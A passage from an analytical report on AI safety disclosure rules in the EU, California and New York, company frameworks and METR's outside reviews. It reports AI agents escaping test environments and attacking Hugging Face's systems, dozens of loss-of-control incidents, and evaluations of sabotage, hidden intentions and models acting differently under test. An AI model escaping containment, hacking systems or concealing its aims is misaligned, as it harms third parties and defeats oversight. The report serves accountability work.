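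By mid-October, the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to another Next Web article, which cited Euronews. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

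Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover this kind of testing, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. This argument is strong when outsiders have never had access to the model, but weaker for the Hugging Face attack. According to KQED, OpenAI blamed more than one model for that attack. OpenAI described one of them as unreleased but did not say the same of GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that Sol was already on the market.

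Under Article 2, testing in real-world conditions also remains subject to the Act. The agents attacked real systems, but OpenAI could argue that it had planned an isolated test and that their escape did not make it a real-world one. If the Commission accepts that argument, it may have little power to demand information about a dangerous model before the model's release.

### New York and other states

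Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Hochul's announcement, developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Anthropic's 30-day rule also runs from the developer's own determination. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so the developer has less room to delay the start of the period but more time to report once it begins.

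New York's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to file a required report or makes false statements. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and issue annual reports. The office could develop more expertise in this area than a general law enforcement agency would have.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" had become law. This helps explain why the laws have some of the same gaps as the companies' own promises. The laws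 may not last in their present form, since the federal government wants a national framework that would override state rules.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's basic approach, in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and governments check their claims. They argue that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and that waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks, so it makes sense to collect evidence first. But they think California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The approach depends on governments checking what companies disclose, and so far California has done more to require documents than to check them.

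### The White House accord

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

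The auditors may therefore start work before the government has settled some of the standards companies should meet. Neither date is a publication deadline. An auditor with good access could discover that a company had left important results out of a system card, but the public would benefit only if the auditor or the company disclosed the omission.

California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties and to report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require audits. SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits of leading developers, and an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030. The federal accord revives the idea of audits but does not make them legally binding.

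### How companies separate legal duties from voluntary promises

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework." This could turn a once-voluntary promise into a legal duty. It also gives companies a reason to put their legal commitments in one document and their more ambitious promises in another, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the one it maintains under the EU Code. The company's Preparedness Framework also covers practices that OpenAI says "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI can therefore argue that breaking a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework does not violate SB 53.

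OpenAI says it will document the results of its risk assessments and safeguards in a Safety and Security Model Report, and will "also publish details" in system cards or other reports when a model launches. It treats the Model Report as the same as California's transparency report, which is confusing because the EU report goes to a regulator in full, while the Californian one is a public summary. OpenAI doesn't explain which parts of the Model Report the public will see.

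For models subject to the EU rules, OpenAI promises to update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Further training or a serious incident could do this. OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

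- the model's capabilities have not materially changed;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

The second exception could matter a lot for a company that releases models as often as OpenAI does. If the more capable model is then delayed by several weeks, the old report could stay out of date for longer than the rule seems meant to allow.

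Two other parts of OpenAI's framework do not fully match California's SB 53. The law requires a developer to explain how it determines that a model is substantially modified, but OpenAI never uses that phrase. It says only that it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, partly to determine whether the EU report needs an update. The law also requires an approach to catastrophic risk from internal use, including risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's framework covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for those oversight risks.

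The legal document covers a risk that the voluntary one no longer does. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the EU Code treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so the Frontier Governance Framework has a section on it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may be more useful than testing before it.

Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary" and says in a footnote that it addresses laws such as SB 53 "in separate compliance frameworks". It reasonably explains that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and should concentrate on the company's most important safety measures. But this separation also means that the 30-day rule for risky internal models is not clearly binding under SB 53 unless a compliance framework repeats it.

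A company may not be able to choose which of its documents the law covers. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy both seem to fit that definition, and a court could decide that a developer has to follow every document that does. The companies could answer that the law refers to "a" framework and that they have clearly identified theirs. Their reading seems more natural, and it avoids punishing a company for making extra promises.

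### Alleged violations of SB 53

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under California's new AI safety law in February 2026, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The allegation concerned safeguards rather than a missing report, but it tested whether a promise in a safety framework had become enforceable. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance". The company said the disputed safeguards applied only to models that combined dangerous hacking abilities with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and it believed the new model lacked that autonomy.

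OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the relevant documents and found them unambiguous.

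OpenAI had explained its interpretation of the framework in the system card, on the day it released the model. If that interpretation only clarified the framework, the company may have complied all along. If it changed the framework's requirements, SB 53 gave OpenAI 30 days to publish the modified framework with a justification. An explanation in a system card would not clearly satisfy that rule. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

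A second allegation, from the Midas Project, was that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one for loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 14 September 2026). Loss of control is one of the four risks in the Frontier Governance Framework, where OpenAI states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of the resulting harm. SB 53 would require a public summary of any such assessment by release day.

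OpenAI published a long system card for Astra on time, with results on self-improvement, which its framework treats as one source of loss of control. OpenAI also describes the rest of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. These points might support a defence that it reported what its framework required, but that defence would be weaker if OpenAI had done a separate assessment and left the results out of the card. Outsiders can't tell from the missing heading whether such an assessment exists.

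Google's upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 raises a similar question. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google first said the upgrade ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. A week later, Google published a model card suggesting that subscribers had been using Gemini 3.1 Pro instead.

If that model was new or substantially modified and above the computing threshold, SB 53 required a transparency report when subscribers got access, not seven days later. Google's statement that it had run tests would not be a defence, because the law sets a deadline for publishing the results. Google's best argument would be that the upgrade did not count as a new or substantially modified model, but that is hard to reconcile with the separate name and card that followed.

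Such cases are difficult to settle from public documents. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement would depend on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

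SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks who have reasonable cause to report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

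### Can anyone enforce a voluntary promise?

A developer that breaks a purely voluntary promise to publish usually faces no direct legal penalty. The White House and Seoul commitments include no penalties, and a member of the public who reads a safety framework has no contract with the company. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers.

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if a company misleads people about it. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. A company would probably violate this rule if it promised to publish test results for every model, then announced that it had published everything while deliberately withholding an alarming result. It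 probably would not violate the rule if it just missed a deadline because the work took longer than expected.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show how far laws older than SB 53 apply to AI developers. The attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The office alleges that OpenAI made misleading public statements that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and that it did not follow its own internal policies.

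The complaint also concerns missing disclosure. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The attorney general also accuses the company of withholding details from investigators and responding to subpoenas largely with public information and redacted communications. A court has yet to rule on these allegations. In an August report, OpenAI acknowledged that its models bypassed controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems. It said it was isolating test environments further, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring, and that the July incident had not affected customer data or its services.

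The state is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every proven violation of the unfair competition law, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. If a court counted only the 53 or more incidents that OpenAI had not made public, the penalties would total about $265,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person who relied on a misleading statement. The court orders may matter more than the money, since they could require OpenAI to improve how it monitors tests of unreleased models.

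If California wins on its claim about misleading statements, companies will have a stronger reason to keep the safety promises they advertise, including voluntary ones. They could also reduce their legal risk by making fewer promises or wording them more vaguely.

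## How can outsiders check whether the published record is complete?

California's investigators subpoenaed OpenAI, so they could compare the testing incidents it reported to them with those it had made public. Researchers and journalists can't issue subpoenas, but they can score developers' published documents to find weak promises and missing facts. A developer can also let an outside reviewer read unpublished documents and report on how well the public version matches them. Both methods depend on documents the developer chooses to share, so they can miss a test result that it never mentions.

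### Scoring promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had previously rated AI companies' risk management. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these groups, for an overall score of 34%.

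A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a moderate one and 100% for the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and a second scored governance. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can challenge any of them.

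| Criterion or group | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| Transparency of evaluation results | 77% | 64% | 43% |
| Public reporting on risks | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Letting outside evaluators publish without interference | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied the best clause on every criterion from its peers would score 54%.

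Anthropic scored highest on transparency of evaluation results because it promised to share them with groups including the public, its staff, its board and the US government. OpenAI promised to publish results for major deployments but did not promise to alert anyone if a model reached Critical. Google DeepMind got 43% for "aiming" to inform governments about certain dangerous models, so a company can get a middling score for transparency without promising to publish anything. The three companies' totals are consistent with a weight of 85% for sharing results, on which they would have scored 90%, 75% and 50% respectively, and a weight of 15% for non-interference, on which all three would have scored zero. For Anthropic, that gives 0.85 × 90% = 76.5%.

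The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and part of the 77% was for promising to notify the US government, a commitment the company has since dropped.

Scoring works well for detecting weakened promises. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "will" update a safety case through further adversarial testing and revised threat models, but in version 3.0 it wrote that it "may" do so if monitoring after release made this necessary. Stelling and colleagues lowered the score for that change, which a casual reader could miss.

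The researchers can't detect a broken promise this way, because they score only frameworks and take them at face value. xAI scored 75% for public reporting on risks, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, although it had released Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers cite this case as a limitation of their method.

Critics noticed the missing card because anyone could use Grok 4. If xAI had tested a model, used it only in-house and kept the results private, its framework would have received the same 75% score, and the scorers would have had no sign that the results existed.

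### Scoring disclosures

Other indices also give credit for what companies actually publish, which can change the rankings. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index asks every developer the same detailed questions. Scorers award one point or none for each question and give an example of an answer that would earn the point. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 model, OpenAI earned only one of the first 29 points, which all concern data and computing resources. It earned that point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it.

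Companies get no points for repeating a vague statement. When asked how it acquires data, OpenAI answered with a passage from its system card about "diverse datasets", and the scorers gave it zero because the exact methods were unclear. OpenAI also got zero for not disclosing how much computing power it used to train the model. That omission matters for enforcement because California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

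A fixed questionnaire works well for information that exists for every model. Every developer used computing power, for example, so a blank answer means it has withheld the figure or doesn't know it. Dangerous-capability tests are harder to cover because scorers can ask whether a company published results for a model on sale, but not about tests of a model they have never heard of.

Counting reports, too, can reveal gaps only if outsiders know which models exist. The finding that leading Chinese developers publish safety results for few of their models depended on being able to list those models. No outsider has an equivalent list of the models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind use internally.

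### What METR has reviewed at Anthropic

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of all or part of Anthropic's risk reports. It also published a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

| Subject | What METR could use | Time to publication | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, written answers and a staff interview | 69 days from the start of the review | Checked it for confidential information; made no changes |
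| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Unredacted report, draft internal review and answers to over two dozen questions | 29 days from the start | Could veto it; METR made one passage vaguer |
| February 2026 Risk Report, automated R&D | Supplement with survey questions and monitoring results, plus material from the Opus 4.6 review | 63 days from the start | Could veto it; made no redactions |
| August 2026 Risk Report, misalignment | Internal version of the report only | 67 days after the report | Could veto or redact it; did neither |
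| August 2026 Risk Report, automated R&D | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | 83 days after the report | Could redact non-public information |
| Research acceleration, October 2026 | About 15 interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use | 7 days after an 11-week visit | Redacted most of the key evidence |

In all five of its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion about the level of risk. Its disagreements were mostly about whether Anthropic had given enough evidence for that conclusion, and several concerned facts that readers could not have discovered from the public text.

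### What the reviewers found

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the most direct attempt to check for missing information. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the company knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

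The checklist did expose an error. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report before publication.

The review process led to other improvements. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident that its model did not behave differently when it recognised a test.

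METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, raises that concern again and also objects that Anthropic had little evidence to set an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic had told METR privately about problems with its own tests. A scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of them, although a basic human check found those tasks no more worrying than the rest. Experiments on whether the model could secretly complete a harmful side task were also flawed, and the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. The flaws in these experiments made the model look more dangerous than it was, but METR reasonably took them as a sign that other experiments might also have undetected problems.

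In its review of the February Risk Report, METR found a mistake in how Anthropic described its main evidence about automated research. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five did not initially choose the lowest option, "Unlikely", so Anthropic questioned them further. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) said Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one.

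The survey's larger flaw was that "unlikely" covered any probability below 50%, so METR could not tell whether the employees thought the chance was close to zero or almost even. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this mainly on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report.

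In these two reviews, METR published one version about the document it originally received and another that took account of Anthropic's corrections. This is useful because readers can see what the company would have told them without a reviewer.

The August Risk Report shows how a public version can mislead without leaving out a whole finding. Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up its progress by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Marking every redaction would not have alerted readers to this difference in emphasis.

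### What reviewers may not see or publish

METR has generally found the redactions in Anthropic's risk reports reasonable. It thought that all five in the Opus 4.6 report protected the company and did little to limit public understanding, though Anthropic could have revealed part of one passage. One redaction that Anthropic attributed to intellectual property covered commercially sensitive material but no intellectual property.

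METR judged only the passages that Anthropic had removed from a finished report, not whether the report should have included other information that Anthropic had shared privately. A company can therefore leave the most awkward material out of the original report and still get a favourable opinion on its redactions. Nobody has accused Anthropic of doing this, and it voluntarily told METR about some awkward facts.

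Reviewers who only read a report may also miss problems that the developer has not noticed. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February report. Even if it had, the unredacted text would not have revealed that Anthropic's filters were not running on contractors' chats, because the company had not yet noticed the gap, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog. A reviewer would have had to test the filters or examine their logs to find it.

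Outside reviews are also limited when the developer controls whether they are published. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 report and the February Risk Report because the two organisations were still piloting the process. METR said it wanted to replace the general veto with a power only to redact. Jurkovic and colleagues were still subject to a veto when they reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, but expected different terms for future projects.

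The terms METR described in November were narrower. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the redacted text. But Anthropic used this power far more than it had used the veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

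METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still can't check its main judgment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Both ranges span Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate. The redacted evidence might not settle the question either, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

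METR took no payment for this work, although Anthropic provided its models for free. METR's dependence on access matters more, because a company that dislikes one review can decline the next. METR's published criticisms suggest that this dependence hasn't silenced it, but outsiders can't see whether it has led METR to soften any of its criticism.

### Outside reviews at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

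Reviews involving OpenAI have had a narrower scope. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its recommendations on OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model with freely downloadable weights. The summary also covers how OpenAI followed up on those recommendations. SecureBio's account of its tests on GPT-6.2 Astra covers one area of risk.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on METR's own model evaluations, with dates and whether the developer was involved. Nine cover OpenAI models, most recently GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and none covers a Google model. Outsiders can compare the measurements in these reports with those in a system card, but they can't use them to tell whether the card matches the developer's internal Capabilities Report.

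Google and OpenAI have let METR examine models they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents could start operating inside a developer without permission. The companies did not have to approve the report, which gave METR more independence than it had in its early reviews at Anthropic. They could redact information, but METR said they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

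However, a company could leave the study without METR announcing it. If only three companies had appeared in the final report, readers could not have told whether a fourth had withdrawn after seeing the findings or had never taken part. Allowing unannounced withdrawals makes it easier to recruit companies for a pilot, but it would be a poor rule for a permanent system.

### Procedural compliance reviews

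A compliance reviewer checks whether a company followed its own rules. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to commission such a review from a third party about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for outside audits. OpenAI got 50% because it provided for outside checks on security and safeguards but not on whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind got 10% for saying it might involve outside experts.

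Those scores are for the promises, so they don't depend on whether a review took place or what it found. Anthropic itself reported its lapses in October 2024.

An outside compliance reviewer with a complete list of models could find missing internal reports by checking whether each model had a preliminary assessment and, where necessary, a Capability Report. The auditors that companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord could do the same. But a purely procedural review would accept a poor decision if staff had completed the right form, even if an employee had written only one line concluding that a dangerous model was unremarkable.

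### How could anyone notice a missing report?

Outsiders can tell that a report is missing only if they learn from another source that it should exist. They know to expect a system card when a product launches, and Anthropic's next Risk Report when its scheduled date arrives. Neither a launch nor a schedule helps them when the duty to publish depends on a determination made in private.

Announcing a review before it is finished can help outsiders notice if it is never published. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 and February reports while the work was under way. If Anthropic had then used its veto, people would have known that a review had begun and could have asked what happened to it.

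A dated record of determinations would work the same way if developers numbered the entries and included questions they had not yet decided. The entries below are invented and use Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models.

| Number | Assessment opened | Decision | Public analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 March | 20 March: risk not significantly greater | Not required |
| 15 | 9 March | 2 April: risk significantly greater | Due by 2 May |
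| 16 | 30 March | Undecided | Not yet required |

On 3 May, anyone could look for the analysis of model 15 and see whether Anthropic had missed its deadline. If the company later deleted that entry, readers would see the numbers skip from 14 to 16. They could also see how long model 16 had been undecided.

Outsiders could not tell from the numbers that the company had left a model off the list. Someone with inside access would have to compare the list with a record staff keep for other reasons, such as the log of models employees can use. METR could add this to its checklist by asking the developer to confirm that the list is complete, then interviewing staff who haven't seen the developer's answer. The reviewer could publish a single sentence confirming that the two records matched, without naming any model.

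None of the three developers promises a public list like this in its framework, and SB 53 does not require one. California's Office of Emergency Services may be able to assemble part of such a list from the confidential summaries it receives about internal models. State lawmakers could require the office to publish the number of summaries each developer sends, without other details. People could then question a company that used powerful models throughout its business but sent no summaries in a year.
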